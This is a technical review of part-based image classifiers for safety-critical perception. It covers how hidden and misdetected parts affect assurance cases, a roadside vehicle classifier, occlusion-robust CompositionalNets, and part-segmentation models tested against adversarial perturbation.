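# Part-based classifiers in safety-critical perception: assurance when parts are hidden or misdetected

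## How part-based classification works and what an assurance case asks of it

A part-based classifier is an image-recognition system that looks for the parts of an object, such as wheels, limbs or anatomical structures, and uses what it finds to decide or check what the object is. Most image classifiers assign a class without first looking for parts, and when a neural network does this, it is hard to tell which features of the picture led to the class. A list of parts is easier to review, because a person can look at the same picture and check whether each part is there.

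That makes parts attractive wherever a wrong classification can injure someone, as in an automated vehicle or an operating theatre. Anyone who deploys a classifier there has to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for the job. Engineers call the written argument an assurance case, or a safety case. This argument is harder to make because parts are often hidden from view and the software that looks for them makes mistakes.

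### From picture to class

In a street camera that has to tell bicycles from kick scooters, for example, a part detector first marks where the parts are: two wheels, a frame, handlebars, a saddle. A part reader then identifies which variant each marked region shows, such as a large spoked wheel or a small solid one. A class-part table lists what each class has: a bicycle has large wheels, an open frame, handlebars and a saddle, while a kick scooter has small wheels, a flat deck, handlebars and no saddle. Finally, a decoder compares the findings with the table. A strict decoder keeps every class compatible with all the reported parts. If one class remains, the decoder names it. If several remain, it returns the whole set or abstains, meaning it declines to name a single class and passes the decision on.

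Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) built a system with all four components in *What You See Is What You Certify*. Its table for traffic signs covers 244 sign codes and five groups of parts. Other designs merge some of these components. The roadside vehicle classifier in *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness* (Caduff, Zahn and colleagues, 2026) has no separate reader because its detector already classifies the front of a truck and the front of a van as different parts.

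Someone has to write the table, and for many objects the right parts are not obvious. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present PartImageNet++, a collection of images with hand-drawn part outlines for 1,000 classes. They took part lists from the Wikidata knowledge base where it had them (a hammer has a handle, a striker and a hammerhead) and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. Neither method worked for the flatworm, so the annotators outlined the whole animal as one part. Parts are easier to choose for vehicles, people and road signs, which is probably one reason so much of the safety work on parts concerns them.

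A system can classify objects from their parts alone, as Caduff and colleagues' does. An earlier version recorded each part as present or absent and fed the results to a decision tree. Caduff and colleagues report that, in that version, an error in detecting one part almost inevitably led to the wrong vehicle class.

Parts can also serve as a gate that accepts a class only if the parts support it. Ngo and colleagues' decoder accepts a class only when the reported parts rule out all the others. A gate may also check how the parts fit together. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes ROCK, a recognition model in which a bird's head and torso count towards "bird" only if they touch. ROCK always picks the best-scoring class and never declines, so this check does not act as a gate.

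The remaining use is as a runtime monitor, a component that checks another component's output during operation and raises an alert. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, ran a detector for heads, torsos, hands and other body parts alongside an ordinary person detector. A detected person with no detected body parts suggests a false detection, and a body part outside any detected person suggests that the main detector has missed somebody. The same part-detector error therefore produces a wrong class in a classifier, usually a needless refusal in a gate, and a false or missed alarm in a monitor.

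Part-based classification is older than deep learning. Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposed that people recognise objects by splitting them into at most 36 kinds of simple volume, such as blocks and cylinders, and that two or three of these in the right arrangement are enough even when the rest is hidden. Deformable part models apply a similar idea in software. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) explains that such a model matches one coarse template to the whole object and finer templates to its parts, then subtracts from the match score a penalty that grows as each part moves away from its expected place. Neural networks trained on whole images later overtook these models in accuracy, and most researchers stopped using them.

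### Unseen parts and absent parts

Six different things can go wrong with a part, or seem to, and four of them leave the decoder with the same blank.

| What happened | What the decoder receives | What that reveals about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Another object hides the part | Nothing | Nothing |
| The part lies outside the frame | Nothing | Nothing |
| The part is in plain view and the detector misses it | Nothing | Nothing, though the system cannot know this |
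| The object has no such part | Nothing | A good deal: it counts against every class that has the part |
| The detector reports a part that is not there | A part | Misleading evidence |
| The reader takes one variant for another | The wrong variant | Misleading evidence |

Part detectors easily make false reports because many parts are hard to recognize on their own. *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (2017) gives the example of a dark round patch, which no detector can confidently identify as a wheel from its appearance. The patch is much more likely to be a wheel if it is on a car, and it can't be one if it is on a dog. But the later calculations require separate evidence about each part, and a detector that uses the rest of the object as context no longer supplies it.

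A part is unseen if the image gives no usable evidence about it, because it is hidden, out of frame or missed by the detector. It is absent if the object does not have it. Recording an unseen part as absent can rule out the correct class. Suppose a cyclist hides a bicycle's saddle and a parked car hides its wheels and frame, so the detector finds only the handlebars. If the pipeline records the saddle as absent, the table rules out "bicycle" and leaves "kick scooter" as the only candidate. The decoder then returns this wrong answer with nothing to mark it as doubtful. If the pipeline records the saddle as unseen, both classes remain possible and the decoder abstains.

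Invented but plausible numbers show the size of the mistake. Suppose the detector finds a visible saddle 95% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time where there is none. When the place for the saddle is in plain view, a blank is 19 times as likely from a scooter (95%) as from a bicycle (5%). If riders hide the saddle in 60% of bicycle views, a bicycle produces a blank 59% of the time, nearly always because of the rider. A blank is then only 1.6 times as likely from a scooter as from a bicycle. A decoder that reads every blank as absence still uses the 19-to-1 ratio, so it overstates the evidence for a scooter.

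Ngo and colleagues deal with this by making "unseen" a separate answer, which their system gives when it cannot locate a part or when the reader's confidence falls below a threshold. As a result, a scooter's missing saddle also stops counting as evidence, unless the system can establish that the place for a saddle is in view and empty. This matters little for a bicycle camera, but in medicine the missing structure may be what the doctor is looking for.

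In ROCK, Li and colleagues weight each pair of touching parts by how often that pair appears in the training images, so a cat's legs, which furniture and fur often obscure, count for less than its head. This helps on average, but a pair that the system does not find adds nothing to the score whether it is hidden or truly missing. The weighting therefore reduces the confusion between hidden and missing parts but does not eliminate it. Other researchers estimate, for each image, the probability that each part is hidden.

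### Counting parts

A simple way to tolerate a lost part is to require only some of the parts. Suppose the detector finds each of the bicycle's five parts 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is then 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, so a system that required all five would reject nearly a quarter of bicycles.

Requiring any four of the five parts raises the probability to 98%, because the five ways to miss exactly one part add 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 20 percentage points. In general, if the detector finds each of n parts with probability p, the probability that it finds at least k of them is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j parts out of n.

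The looser rule also misclassifies more objects as bicycles. Suppose that when the detector sees something that is not a bicycle, it falsely reports each part 5% of the time, again independently. It then reports all five parts about 3 times in 10 million, and at least four about 3 times in 100,000. The error rate rises about a hundredfold but remains very low, and most engineers would gladly accept the increase to recover the missing fifth of all bicycles.

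Now suppose a parked car hides both wheels in 10% of views. The detector can find at most three of the five parts in those views, so the four-of-five rule fails there, ignoring false detections. Overall recognition drops to 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%.

| Rule | Recognised, independent misses | Falsely accepted, independent errors | Recognised when one object hides two parts in 10% of views |
|---|---|---|---|
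| All five parts | 77% | 3 in 10 million | 70% |
| Any four | 98% | 3 in 100,000 | 88% |
| Any three | 99.9% | 1.2 in 1,000 | 98% |

Careful testing would show each wheel's detection rate falling from 95% to 85.5%, but a tester who measures all five rates correctly and then combines them as if they were independent will predict 94% recognition for the four-of-five rule. The true figure is 88%, so the calculation misses half of the failures. For the all-five rule, the same calculation underestimates recognition, predicting 63% when the true figure is 70%. That rule fails if any part is missing, so losing two parts in the same view is no worse than losing one. The four-of-five rule, which an engineer adopts to tolerate one lost part, fails when two are lost together.

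Shared causes distort the figures for false acceptance even more. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains something that sets off all five detectors at once, such as a life-size photograph of a bicycle on the side of a van. False acceptance is then at least 1 in 1,000 under every rule in the table, more than 3,000 times the calculated figure for the strictest rule. Requiring more parts does not help, because the photograph shows them all. Similarly, Ngo and colleagues say that the number of reported parts that rule out the closest rival class is informative only if misreads are rare and have no common cause.

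The same problem affects test data. Successive video frames of one cyclist are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames of 50 cyclists are closer to 50 tests than to 10,000. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) counts only the frame in which an object first comes into the camera's view, so that an assessor can reasonably treat the images as independent.

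### What an assurance case has to contain

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, take their definition of an assurance case from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. An assurance case is a reasoned, auditable document that supports a top-level claim about a system. It contains the claim, evidence such as test results and other findings, an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions on which the argument depends.

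The bicycle calculation has this structure. The claim is that the system recognises 98% of bicycles, the evidence is a test in which the detector found each part 95% of the time, and the argument is the four-of-five sum, which assumes that detections are independent. When the parked car hides several parts at once, that assumption fails and the claim no longer holds, even though the sum is correct. An assessor with limited time should therefore challenge the assumption first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) extends this to a general rule that engineers should not combine pieces of assurance evidence without asking whether they depend on one another or could fail from a common cause.

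Real assurance cases stack many such steps, so that a claim at one level serves as evidence for the claim above it. Engineers build them in stages, from the hazards down to the tests. Some assumptions become limits on use. Adler and Klaes give the example of a machine that finds workers with an infrared camera. It works only if body heat gets through the workers' clothing, so the case may have to restrict what people wear near the machine. Similarly, a case for a part-based classifier might require a minimum share of the object to be in view, or ban camera positions from which street furniture regularly hides the same parts.

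This form of argument is now part of regulation for automated vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley reviewed the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and noted that it sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers therefore have no fixed detection rate to meet and must explain why their own figures are good enough.

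Those figures are hard to reach with a single classifier. Functional-safety standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level. Adler and Klaes write that the target at the strictest level is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 each time the function has to act, and they put the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Part counting is attractive because five detectors that each err one time in twenty have a calculated rate of 3 false acceptances in 100,000, which is inside the strictest band. But the standards apply those targets only to random hardware faults, and they class every software fault as systematic. The photographed bicycle is a systematic fault because it can fool the detectors each time the van drives past.

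A low overall error rate would also not be enough to show that a detector is safe, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 street scenes contain a pedestrian. A detector that misses 50 of them and makes no false detections is 99.5% accurate, and so is one that finds all 100 but reports a pedestrian in 50 scenes that have none. A detector that never reports a pedestrian is still 99% accurate. A missed pedestrian can mean that the vehicle does not brake for a person. A false detection can mean hard braking on a clear road, which mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. Adler and Klaes make the same point about protective functions in general, where failing to act is the obvious danger but a shutdown at the wrong moment can be dangerous too.

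In surgery, by contrast, wrongly reporting that it is safe to cut is worse than wrongly reporting that it is not yet safe. The first error may lead the surgeon to divide a structure that can't easily be repaired, while the second makes the operation longer. An assurance case therefore needs a separate claim for each kind of error, with its own evidence and limit, and those limits determine how many parts to require. Schwaiger and colleagues' monitor raises its alert for a missed person when it finds a single unexplained body part, but there is good reason for a check before cutting to require every structure on the list.

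## A roadside vehicle classifier that depends on its part detector

Caduff and colleagues built their classifier to count traffic. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and the system sorts each one into one of 19 categories, from cars and buses to tankers and car transporters. According to Hochschule Luzern's project page, *Vision-based Vehicle Classification*, the team aims to develop a camera-based product that meets a German standard for traffic counters, TLS 8+1 A1, and outperforms the laser scanners that dominate this work. Although a miscounted truck is unlikely to hurt anyone, the case is a good one to start with because the whole path from part to class is easy to follow and the team tried two ways of turning the same part detections into a category.

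### Version one: a decision tree

The team collected 4,779 images and marked 16 kinds of part in them, including wheels, the fronts of different vehicle types, and loads such as a tank, an open trough or a box-shaped "cuboid". The collection is uneven, with 1,258 cars but only 23 tractor trucks (the front unit of an articulated truck, driving without its trailer).

A YOLO network, a type of detector that finds and labels objects in one fast pass, looks for the parts. For each part it reports a position, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. On ordinary test images, it finds at least 96% of the examples of every kind of part, and at least 97% of its reports are correct.

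Version one keeps each detection that scores at least 0.5 and then ignores the score, so a part is either present or not. Parts alone do not separate every category. For example, a tractor truck and a truck with a low load have the same parts. Version one therefore also measures features such as the number of wheels on the road and the distance between the first and last. A small separate classifier uses the wheel spacing to decide whether a truck is articulated. A decision tree then branches on one feature after another until it reaches a category.

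Caduff and colleagues traced one misclassification to a single part. The vehicle was an articulated dump truck, whose load is a trough. This trough had tall sides, and the detector labelled it a cuboid. In the tree, the cabin and wheel spacing still lead correctly to the articulated trucks, but the wrong label then selects the branch for a cuboid load, which ends at the ordinary articulated truck. No later step rechecks this choice. The error was easy to diagnose because anyone can see from the picture that the load is not a box.

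The claim that a wrong part "almost inevitably" produces a wrong class looks too strong. The detector's published error rates imply about 24 missed parts and 30 false ones in each test round of 956 vehicles, yet the tree misclassifies only about 14 vehicles. Either the part errors are concentrated in a few vehicles, or the tree classifies many vehicles correctly despite them, presumably because each path through the tree uses only some of the features.

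### Version two: where each part should lie

The second version keeps the part detector and replaces everything after it. It uses the detector's confidence and whether the part lies where a vehicle of that category should have it, both of which the tree mostly discards.

The system first needs images in which positions are comparable. Each camera is fixed, so engineers can calibrate it once from the known dimensions of a common vehicle, then transform its images so that the side of every vehicle appears flat and at the same scale. This only needs to be accurate to within about 10%.

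From the training images, the system then learns where each part tends to lie in each category. Wheels on an articulated truck have several usual positions, for example, while a bus has one front. This gives 69 pairs of part and category, each with its own map of expected positions. For a detection at position x, the location score for one expected position m is

L = exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ (4Σ)⁻¹ (x − m))

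where Σ describes how widely that part's position varied in training. If there are several expected positions, the system takes the highest score. L is 1 when the part is exactly where it should be and falls towards 0 with distance. The factor of 4 doubles the tolerated spread, which Caduff and colleagues found made the final step easier to train. Measured along one direction, a part two standard deviations from its expected position scores 0.61, and a part six standard deviations away scores 0.01.

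Next, the system multiplies each location score by the detector's confidence s, adds up the results for all detections of that part, and divides by the number n that the category should have:

P = (s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + …) / n

Suppose an articulated truck should show five wheels and the detector finds all five in the right places, each with confidence 0.9. The part score is then 0.9. If the detector misses one wheel, the score drops to 0.72. If it finds all five but also reports a sixth on the roof with the same confidence, six standard deviations from any expected position, the score rises by only 0.002.

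The last step is softmax regression. For each of the 19 categories, the system computes a weighted sum z of the 69 part scores. It converts each sum into a probability by dividing exp(z) by the total of exp(z) over all categories, then selects the most probable category. An engineer can still inspect which parts raised or lowered a category's sum, but there are 1,311 weights, 69 for each category, and a path through a decision tree is easier to read.

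This spatial check protects against parts in implausible places but does much less against the wrong part in the right place. A trough mislabelled as a cuboid lies just where a cuboid load should be, so the wrong category gets a nearly full score. Consistent with this, version two classified 96.5% of articulated dump trucks correctly and the tree 97.6%, a difference of one truck among 86. The check also would not reject a life-size photograph of a vehicle, because all the parts in it are correctly arranged.

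### The threshold test

To test how false detections affect the two versions, Caduff and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.001, so that it also output its least confident detections, most of which are wrong. They ran version two twice, once with the original confidence scores and once with every score below 0.5 raised to 0.5 to make weak detections appear more reliable.

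| Detection threshold | Decision tree | Softmax, original scores | Softmax, scores raised to at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

The tree's error rate rises almost fivefold, from 1.5% to 7.1%. Version two's error rate does not change with the original scores, but this is nearly guaranteed, because the formula multiplies a guess with confidence 0.002 by 0.002, which almost removes it. The last column is a better test of the spatial check, and errors there rise only from 1.4% to 2.0%. Even this test is fairly mild, since a detector that mistakes a reflection for a wheel may do so with a confidence of 0.9.

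For comparison, the team trained an ordinary network on whole images from the same collection. It reached 98.3%, so reading the parts first did not reduce accuracy. But this baseline is a small network with four convolutional layers, and a stronger one might have done better. It also has no part-detection threshold to lower, so the experiment does not show whether either part-based version withstands disturbance better than a whole-image network.

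With clean detections, graded scores improve accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Research on concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable attributes and infer the class from them, has similarly mixed results. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared hard yes-or-no attributes with graded ones in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. On bird photographs, grading raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.8% when they trained both stages together, but not when they trained the stages separately (64.4% hard, 63.9% graded), as Caduff and colleagues did. On a set of animal photographs, grading raised accuracy by about two points with either training method.

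A drawback of grading is that a graded score can carry information about the image beyond the attribute it is supposed to describe. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions that some researchers prefer hard attributes for this reason and because a person can correct them more easily. The main argument for grading in a vehicle classifier is therefore its tolerance of false parts.

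### Extra parts are not hidden parts

Lowering a threshold can only add detections, so the test, if anything, made missed parts rarer. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), which uses the same threshold of 0.001 on a pedestrian detector, makes the point about added detections for its own candidates. Caduff and colleagues did not test either version on vehicles with parts covered up. They also did not try the easier substitute of raising the threshold or deleting some detections before the final step.

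We can therefore infer little from their 98.6% about what happens when a van in the nearer lane hides the trough of a dump truck. The part score for the trough falls to zero, so version two, like ROCK, scores a hidden part the same as an absent one. The system is left with a cabin and some wheels, which is roughly what it would also find on a tractor truck or a truck with a low load. The problem starts in the detector, because object detectors provide no probability that a region is empty, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out.

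Wheels are a partial exception, because losing one of five leaves most of the score intact. A load or a front usually appears only once, so losing it removes all of that part's support for the correct category.

Covering a vehicle also makes its remaining parts harder to find. *DeepVoting* (2017) trained Faster R-CNN, a common detector, to find parts on uncovered vehicles, then pasted unrelated objects over the test images. The detector's mean average precision, a score that falls with both missed and false detections, dropped from 73.6 to 48.3 with 20–40% of the vehicle covered and to 23.0 with 60–80% covered. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the test counts fully hidden parts as targets. But the detector still did poorly when given the correct locations to examine, which suggests that the covering objects also made it worse at identifying the parts there.

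The roadside setting keeps this problem small, but only by limiting where the system can work. *Exploring the Limits of Vanilla CNN Architectures for Fine-Grained Vision-Based Vehicle Classification* (Caduff, Zahn and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, explains that large vehicles can completely hide small ones, which restricts roadside cameras to two-lane roads with one camera per lane. The team tried mounting the cameras overhead instead, but the same type of network, trained on a similar number of overhead images, was considerably less accurate because details that distinguish some of the classes were hard to make out from above.

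### What a moving vehicle would change

If the camera were mounted on a car, the calibration would fail first. The camera would see other vehicles from behind, from the front and at changing angles, and a map of where parts lie on a truck's side is useless when only its rear doors are in view. Distance also changes how far apart the parts appear in the image. In *DeepVoting*, a car's headlight lies about 64 pixels to the side of its wheel and 48 pixels above it, but only in a side view at one fixed scale, so the system needs an extra network to estimate the vehicle's size first.

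*On-road vehicle detection through part model learning and probabilistic inference* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) handles changing angles by learning a separate model of part positions for each main viewpoint, along with maps of which viewpoints are likely at each place on the road. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) represents the object as a three-dimensional volume and derives its part-like concepts from that volume. Either method could replace the flat map. But the evidence for spatial consistency in the roadside system would not apply to the new version, and engineers would have to repeat the false-part test for each viewpoint, including cases where the system estimates the viewpoint wrongly.

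They would also have to check the confidence scores, since version two multiplies by them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, warns that confidence often stops matching the actual chance of being right. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the confidence of YOLO detectors stayed fairly accurate in bad weather, while that of DETR, which has a different architecture, was inaccurate in clear weather and worse at night. But even accurate confidence scores do not help with parts the detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that erred mostly by missing objects when researchers moved it from one set of driving images to another. That study concerned whole objects, but if part detectors behave the same way, the threshold test simulated the less likely failure.

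The roadside results also come from images that another detector had already cropped around a vehicle, so any vehicle that detector missed does not count as an error. That is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but tests of a driving system would have to count missed vehicles too.

Caduff and colleagues' classifier has no class for objects that fit none of the 19 categories. It always assigns the most probable category, so it would label a horse-drawn cart as some kind of motor vehicle. The German counting scheme has a class for vehicles that the equipment cannot identify, which is the "+1" in its name according to Isarsoft, a traffic-analysis company. The classifier could use its probabilities to decide when to abstain, but someone would have to choose a cut-off and measure how many vehicles the system then leaves unclassified and how many errors remain.

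*Segment Any Vehicle* (2025) provides some data for such tests, with 11,665 vehicle images and 97,471 labelled parts. But it divides vehicles into 13 kinds of part and the roadside system uses 16, so engineers would have to match the two sets or retrain the detector.

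## Compositional networks and part segmentation tested on covered and altered images

The roadside classifier gives a hidden load the same score as a missing one because its formula cannot represent an object in front of the vehicle. Adam Kortylewski, Alan Yuille and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University addressed this from 2019 onwards with a family of classifiers called CompositionalNets. For each place in the image, a CompositionalNet compares two explanations: the expected piece of the object is visible there, or something else is in the way.

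### From network features to parts

A CompositionalNet starts from an ordinary trained image-recognition network with its final classification step removed. The remaining network turns an image into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers at each position describing the patch of image there. Researchers collect these lists from the training images and cluster them. Patches in the same cluster look alike and often show the same thing. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) found clusters for the top of a bicycle wheel, the side of a school bus and the tail fin of an aeroplane.

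Training needs only a class label for each image, so nobody has to outline or name parts. But this leaves no class-part table to review for an assurance case, so an assessor has to look at sample patches and judge what each cluster represents.

The system then learns four maps for each class, showing how often each cluster occurs at each grid position. Training divides the images among the four maps roughly by viewpoint. The researchers also build five occluder models from random photographs that contain none of the target objects. These models record how common each cluster is, regardless of position. Some fit plain surfaces best, and others fit textured ones.

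*Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which recorded whether each cluster was present or absent at each position. *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version was poor at locating occluders. The team therefore replaced the present-or-absent records with a probability distribution over the features themselves.

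### How a hidden part drops out

Let f be the list of features at position p, scaled to length 1, and let μₖ be the centre of cluster k. The likelihood of f under that cluster is

vₖ(f) = exp(σ μₖ·f) / Z

The product μₖ·f is largest when the features match the cluster centre. The constant σ, which the team set to 30, controls how fast the likelihood falls as they diverge, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given class and viewpoint, the object model at position p is a weighted sum over clusters:

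Eₚ = Σₖ αₖ vₖ(f)

Here αₖ is the weight that training gave cluster k at that position. The occluder model has the same form, but its weights βₖ are the same for every position and class:

Oₚ = Σₖ βₖ vₖ(f)

The system uses whichever of the five occluder models fits best. If π is the assumed probability that any one position is covered, the score for class y is

S(y) = maxₘ Σₚ max( log[(1 − π) Eₚ], log[π Oₚ] )

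Each position contributes the score of the better of its two explanations. The highest total across viewpoints m becomes the class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose the system has to choose between a bicycle and a motorbike, and a litter bin hides the bicycle's pedals. The likelihoods below are invented and already include π.

| Place | What the image shows | Bicycle model | Motorbike model | Occluder model |
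|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Thin spoked wheel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Middle | Litter bin | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Top | Narrow saddle | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Without an occluder model, the bicycle's total is 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.00024 and the motorbike's is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0004. The system wrongly classifies the object as a motorbike because the bin scores higher as an engine (0.02) than as pedals (0.001). With an occluder model, both classes use 0.05 for the middle position. The totals become 0.012 and 0.001, which favours the bicycle by 12 to 1. The hidden part cancels out, so this ratio comes only from the wheel (6 to 1) and the saddle (2 to 1).

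This works only if the occluder model fits the covered area better than both class models do. If a parked motorbike, rather than a bin, hides the pedals, the motorbike's engine may fit the motorbike model better than any occluder model, and it then counts as evidence for the wrong class.

The occluder model also weakens the evidence from a part that is truly absent. The bicycle and the kick scooter also illustrate this when the place for the saddle is in plain view and empty. The scooter model might give that empty place a likelihood of 0.4 and the bicycle model 0.001, which would be 400 to 1 against a bicycle. But the occluder model's likelihood of 0.05 can replace the bicycle model's, which reduces the ratio to 8 to 1. A CompositionalNet therefore errs in the opposite direction from the roadside classifier.

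The formula also treats each position as covered or uncovered independently of its neighbours, although a real bin covers a block of them. So the gap between two scores is a poor guide to how certain the answer is, or to when the system should abstain.

### Tests on covered vehicles

The team tested the idea on a set of covered vehicle photographs now known as Occluded PASCAL3D+. It shows six kinds of vehicle, from bicycles to aeroplanes, with white boxes, random noise, textures or cut-out pictures of other objects pasted over 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the vehicle. In a shorter paper also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) added photographs with real occlusion from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They sorted these vehicles by how much was visible, which gave 2,036 uncovered vehicles and 768, 306 and 73 at the three levels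 of covering.

The table compares two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNeXt, with a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt. The figures come from Kortylewski and colleagues' longer 2020 paper.

| Test and training | Classifier | Uncovered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects; trained on uncovered vehicles | VGG-16 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 62.2% |
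| | ResNeXt | 99.7% | 94.5% | 76.7% | 55.9% |
| | CompositionalNet | 99.7% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| Real occlusion; same training | VGG-16 | 97.8% | 86.8% | 79.1% | 60.3% |
| | ResNeXt | 98.7% | 90.7% | 85.9% | 75.3% |
| | CompositionalNet | 98.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.7% |
| Real occlusion; trained on COCO vehicles with pasted occluders | VGG-16 | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| | ResNeXt | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
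| | CompositionalNet | 99.0% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 91.8% |

The CompositionalNet has a large advantage when training includes no covered vehicles. People still do better. Five volunteers correctly classified 98.3% of the most heavily covered PASCAL3D+ vehicles.

Most of the CompositionalNet's advantage disappears when the ordinary network, ResNeXt, is also trained with pasted occluders. On the 73 most heavily covered COCO vehicles, the CompositionalNet scores 91.8% and ResNeXt 89.0%, a difference of two images. Over all 1,147 covered vehicles, the CompositionalNet classifies about nine more correctly than ResNeXt, but it also misclassifies about a dozen more of the uncovered ones. An engineer who can produce varied training data therefore gains little accuracy from the compositional design, although the CompositionalNet does show which regions it treated as covered.

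The occluder model's contribution depends on what covers the vehicle. Kortylewski and colleagues tested their 2019 version with and without it. With white boxes over 60–80% of the vehicle, accuracy was 26.1% without the occluder model and 70.2% with it. With cut-out objects, which are more realistic, accuracy was 84.3% without it and 87.1% with it, so most of the accuracy in that case came from the maps of where parts occur.

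The 2019 version was more robust but less accurate on uncovered vehicles, scoring 92.1% against VGG-16's 98.6%. To fix this, the team used the compositional model only when the ordinary network's confidence fell below 0.6, which brought accuracy back to 98.3%. But this relies on the network's confidence being low whenever it is wrong. On the heavily covered COCO vehicles, the combination scored 69.9% and the compositional model alone 76.7%, so the network must have misclassified some of them with confidence of at least 0.6.

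Later versions lose almost no accuracy on uncovered vehicles, but the loss returns with more classes. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, a ResNeXt trained with masked patches classified 97.1% of uncovered images correctly. The CompositionalNet classified 94.2% correctly, making twice as many errors. With 60–80% of the object covered, the CompositionalNet was more accurate, at 16.0% compared with 10.5% for the ResNeXt, but both scores are too low to be of any use in a safety function.

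A CompositionalNet can also output a map of the places it treats as covered, which could help a runtime monitor or a person reviewing a failure. Kortylewski and colleagues compared these maps with the true outlines of the occluders and found them considerably more accurate than those of the 2019 version. However, they scored the maps only on images the classifier got right, and a monitor would need them most on images it got wrong.

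### Inferring a hidden part from its neighbours

While a CompositionalNet ignores a hidden part, *DeepVoting*, from the same university, is designed to locate it. The network first finds small visual cues, such as one side of a windscreen. In a voting step, each cue then adds to the score for a part at the place where that part usually lies relative to the cue. Because cues can be some distance from the part, they can still contribute when the area around it is covered. A cue that the network does not find adds nothing to the part's score but does not lower it.

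On uncovered vehicles, this network finds parts slightly less well than Faster R-CNN. With 60–80% of the vehicle covered, its mean average precision is 31.6, compared with 23.0 for Faster R-CNN, and a version that also uses cues from outside the vehicle reaches 35.2. In one example, a bird completely hides a car's number plate, but the network still locates the plate, largely from the windscreen.

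A visible windscreen can help estimate where a hidden number plate should be, but the plate is still unseen. A decoder that counts the windscreen and the plate as two findings therefore counts the same evidence twice. This is one form of leakage, in which information from elsewhere in the image influences what the system reports about a part.

### Classifying from part outlines

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used parts that people had outlined and named. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a part or to the background, producing one mask per part. A very small classifier then names the object using only the masks. In one version, it receives just five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the horizontal and vertical position of the centre, and the spread in each direction. None of these numbers indicates whether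 a part with a low score is hidden or absent.

The team trains both stages together, minimising

L = (1 − c) × classification error + c × segmentation error

where c sets how much the part outlines matter. Because the classification error also adjusts the segmentation network, its masks may come to carry hints about the class that have nothing to do with the parts.

The main test was adversarial perturbation, which means small changes to an image crafted to cause an error. No pixel could change by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Both the part model and an ordinary ResNet-50 of similar size were trained on attacked images. Of the two training methods, one favours accuracy under attack and the other can be balanced to keep accuracy high on unaltered images. The Cityscapes task was to tell people from vehicles in crops from street scenes, and PartImageNet consists mostly of images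 of animals.

| Images | Training favours | ResNet-50, unaltered | ResNet-50, attacked | Part model, unaltered | Part model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | Attacked images | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| PartImageNet | Unaltered images | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | Attacked images | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Cityscapes | Unaltered images | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |

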